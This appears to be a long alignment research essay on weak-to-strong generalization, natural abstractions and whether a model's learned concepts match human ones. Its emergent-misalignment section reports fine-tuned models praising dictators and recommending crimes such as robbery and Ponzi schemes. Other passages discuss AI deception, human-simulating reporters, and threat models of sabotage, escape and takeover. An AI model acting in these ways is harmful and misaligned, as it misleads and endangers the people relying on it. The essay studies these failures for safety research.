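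Early stopping would also produce this rise and fall in accuracy, so the pattern can't separate the explanations. Other experiments could:

| Experiment | If a richer latent concept does the work | If training only filters out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain the student on text with little about the concept | Improvement mostly disappears | Improvement remains |
| Use a student with the same pretraining as its supervisor | Little improvement | Improvement remains |
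| Compare the errors it corrects with its answers before training | It mostly corrects errors on questions it could already answer | Little connection |

Yao and colleagues found that the earliest copies did not outperform their supervisors, which favors the latent concept explanation. But those copies had poor representations of almost everything, so they might have failed for more general reasons. A better comparison would use two students of the same size and general ability, only one of which had learned the concept in pretraining.

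Unsupervised elicitation is stronger evidence, because methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization reach high accuracy without a supervisor whose errors could be filtered out. When there is a supervisor, filtering probably still helps, since OpenAI's students would have been more accurate if training had stopped at the best moment. But students trained for the full run also usually outperformed their supervisors.

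## Natural abstractions: why a model's concepts might match ours

The match premise requires a model's concept of safety or honesty to agree with people's on cases that nobody can judge. The best-known reason to expect this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. According to the hypothesis, many different learners, including people and neural networks, arrive at roughly the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world.

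### Gears, apples and distant effects

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

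A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox only needs to know the gear's angle of rotation. Noise wipes out the effects of each atom's motion before they reach anything far away. Wentworth expects learners to converge on similar concepts because their capacity is limited. A simulation that tracked every atom would have no use for the concept of a gear, but a system that can keep only a little information does best to keep what helps it predict things elsewhere.

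In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth also points to how quickly babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. Each labeled image rules out only half of the remaining ways, so learning the right one from labels alone would take about 2^1,000,000 images, but a baby needs only one or two. Babies must already have a good idea of which things deserve a word before anyone names them.

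Weak-to-strong methods also assume that a few labels are enough when the learner already has the concept. But babies have the same kind of brain as their parents, so their ability to learn from a few labels is better evidence that people's concepts match each other's than that a neural network's concepts would match people's.

The hypothesis is also much less useful if concepts lie on a continuum. One learner might track a gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks some mixture of the two. If learners could end up with any mixture, a model's concept of safety might be close to people's and still differ in the cases that matter.

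### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state the idea precisely. A latent, written Λ, is something a learner infers rather than observes, such as the temperature of a gas. It is a natural latent over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
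- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, or close to it.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 700 heads, we should expect about 700 in the second. But if we already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, we would learn nothing new about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because we can estimate the bias from either batch alone, usually to within about three percentage points.

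By contrast, the result of the first flip fails redundancy, because we can't work it out from the second batch. Whether the coin favors heads or tails fails mediation, because even if we know it favors heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch should make us expect more heads in the second than seeing 600 would.

(No finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also use a looser definition of natural latents, and conjectured that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, to a comparable approximation. Their first proof failed, but an update to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announces a new one.)

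Their central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Each observation reveals the redundant latent, so the observations share that information, and the mediating latent accounts for everything they share. The theorem also holds approximately. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other was mostly heads. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

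### Translating between two learners

Suppose a person and a model each have a latent that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. The translation theorem has two assumptions:

1. The person and the model assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
2. Each of their latents satisfies mediation.

The person can then be sure that the model's latent determines theirs, whatever latent the model uses, if and only if the person's latent also satisfies redundancy. For example, the model might represent the coin by its exact shape and the density of the metal at every point. If this description explains everything the two batches have in common, it also determines the bias.

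The "if" part follows from the central theorem. For the "only if" part, the model could use all of X₁ as its latent, since X₁ accounts for anything it shares with X₂. X₁ alone must then determine the person's latent. The model could equally use X₂, so X₂ alone must also determine the person's latent, which makes that latent redundant by definition.

In the terms of the literature on eliciting latent knowledge, the theorem proves that a direct translator exists under these conditions, but it doesn't limit how complicated the translator is. If the model stored its latent in encrypted form, the latent would still determine the person's concept, but nobody could compute the translation in practice. Weak-to-strong training has the much stronger requirement that a little fine-tuning can connect the concept to the output.

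The assumption of equal predictions is also hard to meet for a superhuman model, which would predict some things better than people do. In the comments on *Natural Latents*, Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem isn't always robust when the two learners agree only approximately. He says that a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, does not have this problem. He also warns that anyone applying these results directly to language models is probably very confused about natural abstractions. The theorem therefore only weakly supports any claim about present models.

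Which latents are natural also depends on how we divide the world into observations. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If X₁ and X₂ are their positions, you can tell the side from either one. If X₁ is instead their center of mass and X₂ the distance between them, you can tell the side only from X₁, so that information is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replies that physical causes act locally, which is a strong reason to divide the world into local patches of space and time. This is a good reply for physical systems such as gases, but it is less clear what the patches would be for a concept like honesty.

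Redundancy fails in some of the cases that matter most for oversight. A commenter on the paper points out that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't determine. In the SmartVault example, a perfect fake looks the same on camera as the diamond, so "the diamond is in the room" is not a natural latent over camera footage. It might be one over a wider set of observations that includes, for example, a chemical test and the robber's later attempts to sell the stone.

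### "Alignment By Default"

Five years before the theorem, Wentworth had argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that ordinary machine learning might produce an AI with human values. Burns and colleagues cite this essay, and its argument closely resembles theirs:

1. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, because it could predict everything they do. But nobody could point to the values within it, so predictive power alone is not enough.
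2. The same is true of trees, yet neural networks trained for prediction often represent "tree" simply, for example as one neuron or one direction in their activations. The likely reason is that "tree" is a natural abstraction.
3. "Human" is probably one too, and values are part of what the concept contains, much as a branching pattern is part of the concept of a tree. A network trained for prediction may therefore have a simple representation of human values.
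4. If people then train the network on data about what they want, it can do well by using that representation.

Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that a simple representation of human values exists. If it does, he thought training had a 10–20% chance of using it successfully. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%, which he roughly halved for the long term.

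Wentworth was much less confident about the last step because data about what people want is always a proxy. It records what they said, clicked or approved, and a learner can fit it best by modeling how people produced it. He hoped the data would be too noisy for the learner to discover this, so the learner would instead use its model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy". This requires data from which the learner can identify the values but not the process that generated the data, and he warned that such data may not exist.

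Burns and colleagues' experiments suggest that such data exists for some tasks. But random noise would hide a predictable bias in the labels only until the student had seen enough of them.

Wentworth expected deception to be the main way this plan would fail. The deception need not be deliberate, because developers would keep whichever systems seemed to work and so select for that appearance. Success would be valuable because an AI that really had human values could help align its successors. But he acknowledged that nobody would know for sure whether the plan had succeeded.

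### What people value and how they value it

Wentworth later said that the essay had failed to distinguish two claims. He endorses the claim that the inputs to human values (the things people care about, such as trees, windows and other people) are natural abstractions. He put the probability of this, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, at 85% or more. He is agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural abstractions, and his main reason for doubt is how much they differ between cultures. For example, "tree" could be a natural abstraction even if "how many trees a city ought to keep" is not.

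The distinction matters for weak-to-strong training because labels usually express values as well as identify things. "This program deletes the user's photographs" uses only concepts of things, but "this program is unacceptable" also depends on how much the photographs matter compared with what the program achieves. People can disagree about this even when they agree on all the facts.

A concept can also be natural only for learners who live among people. Aliens would be unlikely to invent the rules of chess, but anyone trying to predict chess tournaments would soon learn them. A language model has to predict what people write, so it will probably represent what they value, even if human values are a historical accident. This seems the most plausible reason to expect models to understand values, but it only gives us reason to expect a concept of what people call good. *Why Care About Natural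 Latents?* (2024) makes the related point that, to pursue human values, a system has to connect its own goals to the concepts people use, not just keep track of "quoted human concepts".

Such a concept is only as definite as people's use of the word. *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people largely share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about how "freedom" applies to particular cases. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole. He isn't confident of this, and he accepts that they may be natural only in an environment made up mostly of human minds.

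### Whether networks converge

Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. He planned to simulate physical systems, compute which information survives at a distance, and check whether networks trained on those systems learn the same summaries. Two years later, nobody had run a major experiment of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from research on other questions.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which found that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly match in which things they represent as similar. The paper suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

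Nearest-neighbor overlap is one way to measure such agreement. Given 1,000 captioned photographs, we find the ten photographs that the vision model represents most similarly to each photograph, and the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to its caption. If four of those captions belong to four of those photographs, the overlap for that photograph is 0.4. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01.

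Models might agree because photographs and text both reflect which things occur together. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains, Huh and colleagues describe an ideal representation in which the similarity of two events a and b equals their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) )

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes and leashes in 5%, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, eight times as often, their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A model could learn this number from photographs or from captions, as long as both represent the same scenes accurately.

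More recent work makes the convergence look weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that part of the apparent agreement may come from the growing number of ways representations can correlate by chance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that better models are more alike only when researchers measure similarity by nearest-neighbor overlap. Models may therefore place the same items close together without sharing the same overall structure.

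Even if models' concepts do converge, the cause could be shared human data rather than the structure of reality. The models learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, much of it from the same internet. Training on this data would still make their concepts resemble human ones, but only while developers keep using it. A model that learned mostly from its own experiments, or from simulations of particles, might converge with others like it on concepts that people don't have.

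There is some evidence that shared human culture doesn't fully explain why models form similar concepts. Models of molecules represent them similarly whether they learn from strings of symbols, graphs or the positions of atoms, and these representations become more alike as the models improve. But people choose which molecules to study, and these models provide little evidence about concepts like harm.

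*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction from Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, whatever brings models closer to that representation should also make their internal representations more similar to human brain activity. Comparing models with brains is more relevant to whether their concepts match ours than comparing two models. However, a model trained on human writing might come to resemble human brains even if neither had found the only sensible way to divide the world into concepts.

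### Horses, cows and dolphins

Similarity scores also can't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies a puzzle from philosophy called the disjunction problem. Suppose a person's "horse" concept also responds to cows on dark nights. The concept could mean "horse" and sometimes be misapplied, or it could mean "horse or cow in the dark" and be applied correctly every time. Similarly, two models could agree perfectly about which programs are alike while both represent "safe or skillfully disguised" rather than just "safe". The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task, which would help when mistakes hurt the system's performance on that task.

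*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more modest claim than Wentworth's. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they faced similar pressures. Learners may likewise converge on similar concepts when their environments and training pressures are similar, and diverge when these change. This claim fits the evidence at least as well as Wentworth's. It also implies that similarity among today's models is only weak evidence about models trained in a new way.

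*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that many systems do not converge on the same abstractions, and asks what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis only covers "most" learners, its defenders can dismiss any exception. Some neural networks are exceptions. Image classifiers have relied more on texture and less on shape than people do, and separate training runs of BERT have generalized differently to new tasks. Defenders can answer that these were small models with narrow training data, and more capable models may well be more alike. But they should then say how capable a model has to be before a mismatch counts against the hypothesis.

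### Which intended tasks have natural concepts

Applied to the tasks that weak labels might describe, the hypothesis gives much more support to some than to others.

| Intended task | Reason to expect a shared concept | What the hypothesis leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Report whether a program deletes files or leaks data | The effects leave many separate traces, on disks, in logs and on other machines | Effects of a kind that people have no concept for |
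| Report whether code does what the user asked | The user's purpose shows in the request, later corrections and how they use the code | Cases the user never thought about |
| Report whether a statement is true | The things that most statements mention are natural abstractions | Whether the model has one concept of truth for every subject |
| Judge whether an act is right | People's moral opinions appear throughout the training text | What people would conclude if they understood more |

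In the first two cases, if the model's concept matches people's where they can check it, we have some reason to expect it to match elsewhere, because the same physical effects or purposes apply. For moral judgments, the hypothesis mostly supports a match with existing opinion. Truth falls between these cases. Ravfogel and colleagues' idea that falsehoods cluster fits the formal definition quite well, since a page's reliability could explain why its sentences tend to be true or false together. But that would be a natural concept of a reliable source, which can still be wrong.

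The hypothesis gives little help with selection, because concepts that compete with the intended one can be natural too. Suppose the owner of the SmartVault answers "Is the diamond in the room?" on Monday and again on Tuesday, and nobody touches the vault in between. If a fake fooled the owner on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, so even someone who knows where the diamond is can learn about one answer from the other. Once we know what the owner believes, we learn nothing more about one answer from the other, and we can infer the belief from either answer. The natural latent over these two labels is therefore the owner's belief, not the location of the diamond.

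## When the model's concept is not what people meant

A student can apply one of its own concepts without error, agree with people on every case they can check, and still answer a different question from the one they asked. This can happen in at least five ways:

- The model has no such concept. Suppose developers want to know which of two programs is easier to understand. A model that finds nothing hard to understand might lack this concept, and the labels could then only select a substitute, such as short functions with many comments.
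- The model has only a near neighbor. For example, it represents "people approve of this" but nothing closer to "this is good".
- Several of the model's concepts fit the labels and come apart later. "True" and "sounds true" agree that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They disagree about the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which sounds false but is true.
- The concept shifts in unfamiliar cases or under optimization. A model might recognize cats in ordinary photographs but give its highest score to a meaningless pattern once a program searches for the most catlike image.
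- Nothing determines which concept a report refers to. The answer "the diamond is there" could correspond to many different facts about a network, and the training answers may not single one out.

A failure of existence, where the model lacks the intended concept, and a failure of selection, where it picks the wrong one of several, can both look like a failure of match in practice. This is because developers may not notice either one until the model works on cases where nobody can determine the right answer.

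### Examples that fit two rules

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with examples that fit two rules at once, followed by a question on which the rules give different answers. One prompt contains 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the pattern of answers rising by one answers 4.

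The researchers tested copies of OLMo3-32B saved at different points in pretraining. Accuracy on this test was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They saw similar swings between "true" and "sounds true" when the examples were obvious truths and falsehoods and the test statements were surprising truths and common misconceptions. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Larger models followed the shallow rule less often but showed the same swings on harder tasks.

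The point at which pretraining stopped can therefore affect which of two concepts a model infers from a few labels. However, these tests put the examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning on thousands of labels might give more consistent results.

### One disagreement in a thousand

Suppose the intended concept and a rival give different answers on 1 item in 1,000, and developers choose items at random. Even if every label is correct, the chance that 1,000 labels include none of these items is

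0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose the model's concept and the intended one disagree on 1 in 1,000 items. If developers label 1,000 items at random, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of those disagreements, and the labels then contain no evidence about which concept is the right one. Developers would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one item on which the concepts disagree.

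Now suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong at random. On an item where the concepts differ, the label matches the intended concept with probability 0.7 and the rival with probability 0.3. The average evidence from that label is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.49 bits

The other 999 items provide no evidence, so the average is about 0.0005 bits per label. At that rate, it takes about 20,000 labels to collect 10 bits, which is enough to change the odds between the two concepts by a factor of about 1,000. If the supervisor's mistakes follow the rival concept, the evidence favors that concept over the intended one, and more labels make things worse.

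Test scores would hardly reveal the problem. If the supervisor gets 70% right and the ceiling is 100%, a student with the rival concept gets 99.9% right and has a PGR of 0.997.

How much the difference matters depends on how developers use the student. If the student screens ordinary programs, it makes one mistake in a thousand. But suppose an assistant writes 1,000 programs and the developers keep the one the student scores highest. There is a 63% chance that the concepts differ on at least one of the 1,000. If the rival concept ranks that program highest, the developers will keep it.

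### A dictionary that makes every answer true

This calculation assumes that each report has a definite meaning. An argument from logic suggests that training a reporter, as in the literature on eliciting latent knowledge, may not give its reports a definite meaning.

In logic, an interpretation maps each word in a set of sentences to something in a domain. A sentence is true under that interpretation if those things are related as the sentence states. Suppose the sentences are the SmartVault owner's answers, the domain is the predictor's internal states, and the reporter supplies the interpretation. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the owner's answers true. The intended interpretation maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the diamond, but another might map it to the predictor's representation of eggs.

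More answers make coincidental matches less likely. If the predictor had a million random yes-or-no variables, about 1,000 of them would match any ten answers by luck. With 40 answers, the chance that even one variable matched would be about one in a million.

But more answers don't rule out an interpretation constructed to fit them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for building one. A reporter could likewise work out what the owner would say and then find a reading of the predictor's states that makes it true. Such a reporter would technically be an honest translator, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

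Truth in this sense is therefore too easy to achieve to be a useful target. Truth about the vault itself may be too hard, because the reporter would have to correct the predictor's mistakes as well as translate its states. An intermediate target is for the reporter to state what the predictor represents, interpreted in the intended way. Researchers who study networks' internal workings could help by training the reporter on their own explanations of small parts of the predictor, but the reporter would also learn any mistakes they made consistently. They could also record when each representation first appears in training, since its origin may help show what it refers to. We know what "Neptune" refers to partly because astronomers gave a particular planet that name in 1846.

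The problem is probably less severe in weak-to-strong training. A linear probe can't construct an elaborate dictionary, and a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to. Causal tests narrow the possibilities further, because changing the predictor's representation of the diamond should change its forecasts about the diamond but not its forecasts about eggs. It would be much harder to use these tests to distinguish "diamond" from "what an expert would take for a diamond", since the two could have nearly the same effects.

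### Insecure code

In the best-known case of training that selected a concept nobody intended, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks completed with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues, who were the first to report this emergent misalignment, saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48.

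The broad misalignment largely disappeared in a control experiment that presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. What the model learned therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in reasoning models that saw no examples of bad advice and only received a reward for giving it. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because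 the model already represents it.

They looked for this representation using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features researchers can examine separately. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, including one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

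### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

"Give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fit the training data equally well and behaved much better on other subjects.

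Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread of bad behavior follows a fairly regular pattern across five models:

Φ⁻¹(rate on a new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α is −1 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 16% of the time. If its rate for medical advice were 84%, its rate for home repair advice would be 34%.

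Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread mainly by making the models learn less of the behavior. Which layers the researchers trained mattered more. When they trained models on medical questions and tested them on home repair, β for unsafe advice was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. The choice of layers hardly affected sycophancy, which was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

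Nadaf offers the most direct evidence that the broad concept exists before the narrow training. He ran identical responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, with a prompt that described the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

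But removing the directions also eliminated the bad advice the model was supposed to learn, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow lesson without the broad one. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the difference in answers between models trained on insecure code and those trained on the educational version. The models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often.

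In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that these models acquire a general evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on questions closer to the training data (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm). Models that they only prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half even though the content was the same.

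Li and colleagues also found that different models don't always represent misalignment in the same direction. When they took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the second model's own direction lowered its misalignment to 1.3%.

These results are good evidence that no single concept of evil explains every case. They could still fit a somewhat narrower concept, such as "careless adviser", which applies most readily to questions that resemble requests for advice. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) similarly reports that a behavior spreads less when models learn it in a context further from their default persona.

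The effect is also less reliable than the early reports suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and finds that an apparently rapid recovery from misalignment came largely from differences in response length. Wen, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same insecure code made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: a latent persona, the intent that the data implies, and the training process itself.

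### What this means for weak labels

Emergent misalignment is partly encouraging for weak-to-strong methods, which also need a narrow set of examples to bring out a broad concept the model already has. Good behavior can spread in the same way. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on examples that follow a written constitution made a model safer even in categories of harm that the researchers had left out of training. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, though the result about response length is a reason for some caution.

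However, the examples elicited a concept that they didn't describe and that few people would have predicted. The same could happen with weak labels, some of which are wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, whether the model became broadly misaligned depended on the share of incorrect answers. A student might similarly learn from its supervisor's errors to act like a careless or malicious annotator.

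This risk may well be small for ordinary weak labels, because they are usually short verdicts rather than written advice, and the supervisor's mistakes are not designed to cause harm. None of these studies trained a student on a weak supervisor's labels. Researchers could test the risk in a small experiment by training students on weak labels about code safety and then asking them unrelated questions.

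### Concepts that may not translate

People already have the concept of a malicious adviser, but a more serious worry is that a superhuman model's most important concepts won't correspond to human ones at all. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, a powerful AI might be unable to express a human concept faithfully, or the translation might be so long that developers would have to specify it very precisely. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would then have its own concept of "human" and might replace us with something that fit that concept and used fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if natural abstraction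 fails in this way. He gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right.

A long translation greatly increases the number of weak labels needed to pick out the intended concept. In the 1-in-1,000 example, each extra bit needed to specify the intended concept instead of its rival requires about 2,000 more labels, so a translation that is 1,000 bits longer would require about two million more.

In a reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky takes a more moderate position. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern actions, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", since how easy something is depends partly on who is trying to understand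 it. He thinks human values and corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction and shutdown) are both heavily reflective.

This is a good reason to doubt that a mind unlike ours would invent our values for its own use, but a weaker reason to doubt that a model trained on human writing would represent them, because it has to predict the people who hold them. One commenter on Wentworth's essay goes further, arguing that an AI might also represent what people would value after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a math problem, for example, helps in predicting the errors students will make. This would support the match premise, but only if people's opinions change in a consistent enough direction for such a concept to be useful.

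Yudkowsky also says that most of his disagreement with Wentworth is probably about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in the direction its builders intend, even if the AI has an adequate translation of that direction. He doubts that it can, which in terms of the four premises is a doubt about selection. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect such training to work reliably either, and that his own hopes generally don't depend on it. Neither of them trusts labels to select the right concepts, though they disagree about whether those concepts exist.

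### Good enough where it is used

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the pessimistic view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call it a good sign that training a model to behave well in one respect can improve it in others, and take this as evidence that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. But they doubt that the "goodness" direction in such a model is real goodness, because many things correlate with goodness and sometimes diverge from it. They don't expect a good result if a superintelligence pushed the world hard in that direction.

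In a December 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes the book's main argument as follows:

1. AIs built with current techniques will have a tangle of strange motivations that happen to produce highly rewarded behavior in training.
2. The world they most want will be basically worthless by human standards.
3. Superintelligent AIs will be able to take over and create that world.

He thinks the first step is plausible but uncertain. Evolution couldn't directly shape people to pursue inclusive genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no such concept, whereas AIs learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training.

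The main objection in Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) is that an AI's motivations don't have to be exactly right unless it is going to optimize the whole future. Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse to seize power, resist shutdown or escape human control. These AIs' concepts only need to produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs they actually encounter. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, such as calling a slightly altered gorilla a school bus, but many are still reliable enough to use.

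Carlsmith also compares an honest AI with a "shmonest" one, which refuses to lie but defines lying slightly differently. People's definitions of honesty already differ a little, usually without disaster. He knows of no argument that slight errors in an AI's refusal to go rogue are as dangerous as slight errors in what it wants for the whole future.

This reply is convincing for some uses of a latent concept and much less so for others. A "shmonest" model that checks ordinary reports will probably be useful. But weak-to-strong plans may turn the elicited concept into a reward model, and training will then search for whatever scores highest. Carlsmith acknowledges that intense search is a reason to worry about generalization. He hopes that search is less of a problem for refusing certain actions than for pursuing an outcome. That may be true of the final assistant, but if it learns what to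 refuse from a reward model with a slightly wrong concept, it could learn to refuse the wrong things.

Carlsmith also concedes that strange motivations are harder for people to predict in new situations. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations in AIs smarter than we are, and wants developers to use any early successes to move quickly to something safer.

### Philosophical questions for a superhuman researcher

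Burns and colleagues assume that hard questions about human values can wait until a superhuman researcher model reliably avoids catastrophe. But the researcher model will probably have to answer those questions itself. This would be an especially difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization, because people couldn't check the answers and might not know what a successful one would look like.

Developers could avoid some of these questions by using the model only for uncontroversial goals, such as extending life or making money. But the researcher model in the original plan is supposed to do alignment research, so it would have to decide, for example, whether an assistant that persuades people with carefully chosen true statements is being honest.

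Another reply is that avoiding catastrophe requires much less philosophical precision than describing an ideal future. In an essay on controlling AIs' motivations, Carlsmith argues that sabotage, escape and attempts to take over the world flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instructions, though he accepts that some cases are subtler. This is a good defense of the assumption as Burns and colleagues state it, but it covers only the first stage, aligning the researcher model, which is then supposed to help align much more capable systems.

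Carlsmith discusses the later stage in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). According to the summary on his podcast page, it starts from the idea that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. The match premise raises one of these questions, because it refers to the answers people would endorse if they understood more. Careful people could disagree about what counts as understanding more, or about which of their present commitments should survive it.

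### Looking for a mismatch without the answers

Developers can look for signs of a mismatch even when they don't know the correct answers. They could train several student models on the same labels, starting from different random values or different pretraining checkpoints, and compare their answers to new yes-or-no questions. If two students disagree on a question, at least one is wrong.

In the 1-in-1,000 example, comparing a student that has the intended concept with one that has the rival on about 3,000 unlabeled items would give a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. People could then label only the items where the students differ. About 20 of these labels, at 70% accuracy, would provide the 10 bits that otherwise take 20,000 labels. Computers would still have to search about 20,000 items to find those 20.

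| Mismatch | Possible sign | When the sign would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| No such concept | Students settle on different substitutes | They all settle on the same one |
| Only a near neighbor | Verdicts change when people in the prompt approve or disapprove | The model has learned what people generally approve of, whatever the prompt says |
| Several concepts fit the labels | Students disagree on unlabeled items | They all learn the same rival |
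| Shift under optimization | The highest-scoring outputs look strange | The outputs are too complicated for people to judge |
| Reference not determined | Changing the supposed representation has the wrong effects on other predictions | The rival has nearly the same effects |

Comparing students would reveal the most when small differences in training lead to different concepts, as with Farquhar and colleagues' probes and Alice's opinions.

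Knowing what a bad concept looks like inside a model also helps. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before their tests of the model's answers did. But they identified that feature by comparing models before and after training that was known to cause misalignment. Researchers couldn't make such a comparison for a concept that differs from the intended one only on questions humans can't answer.

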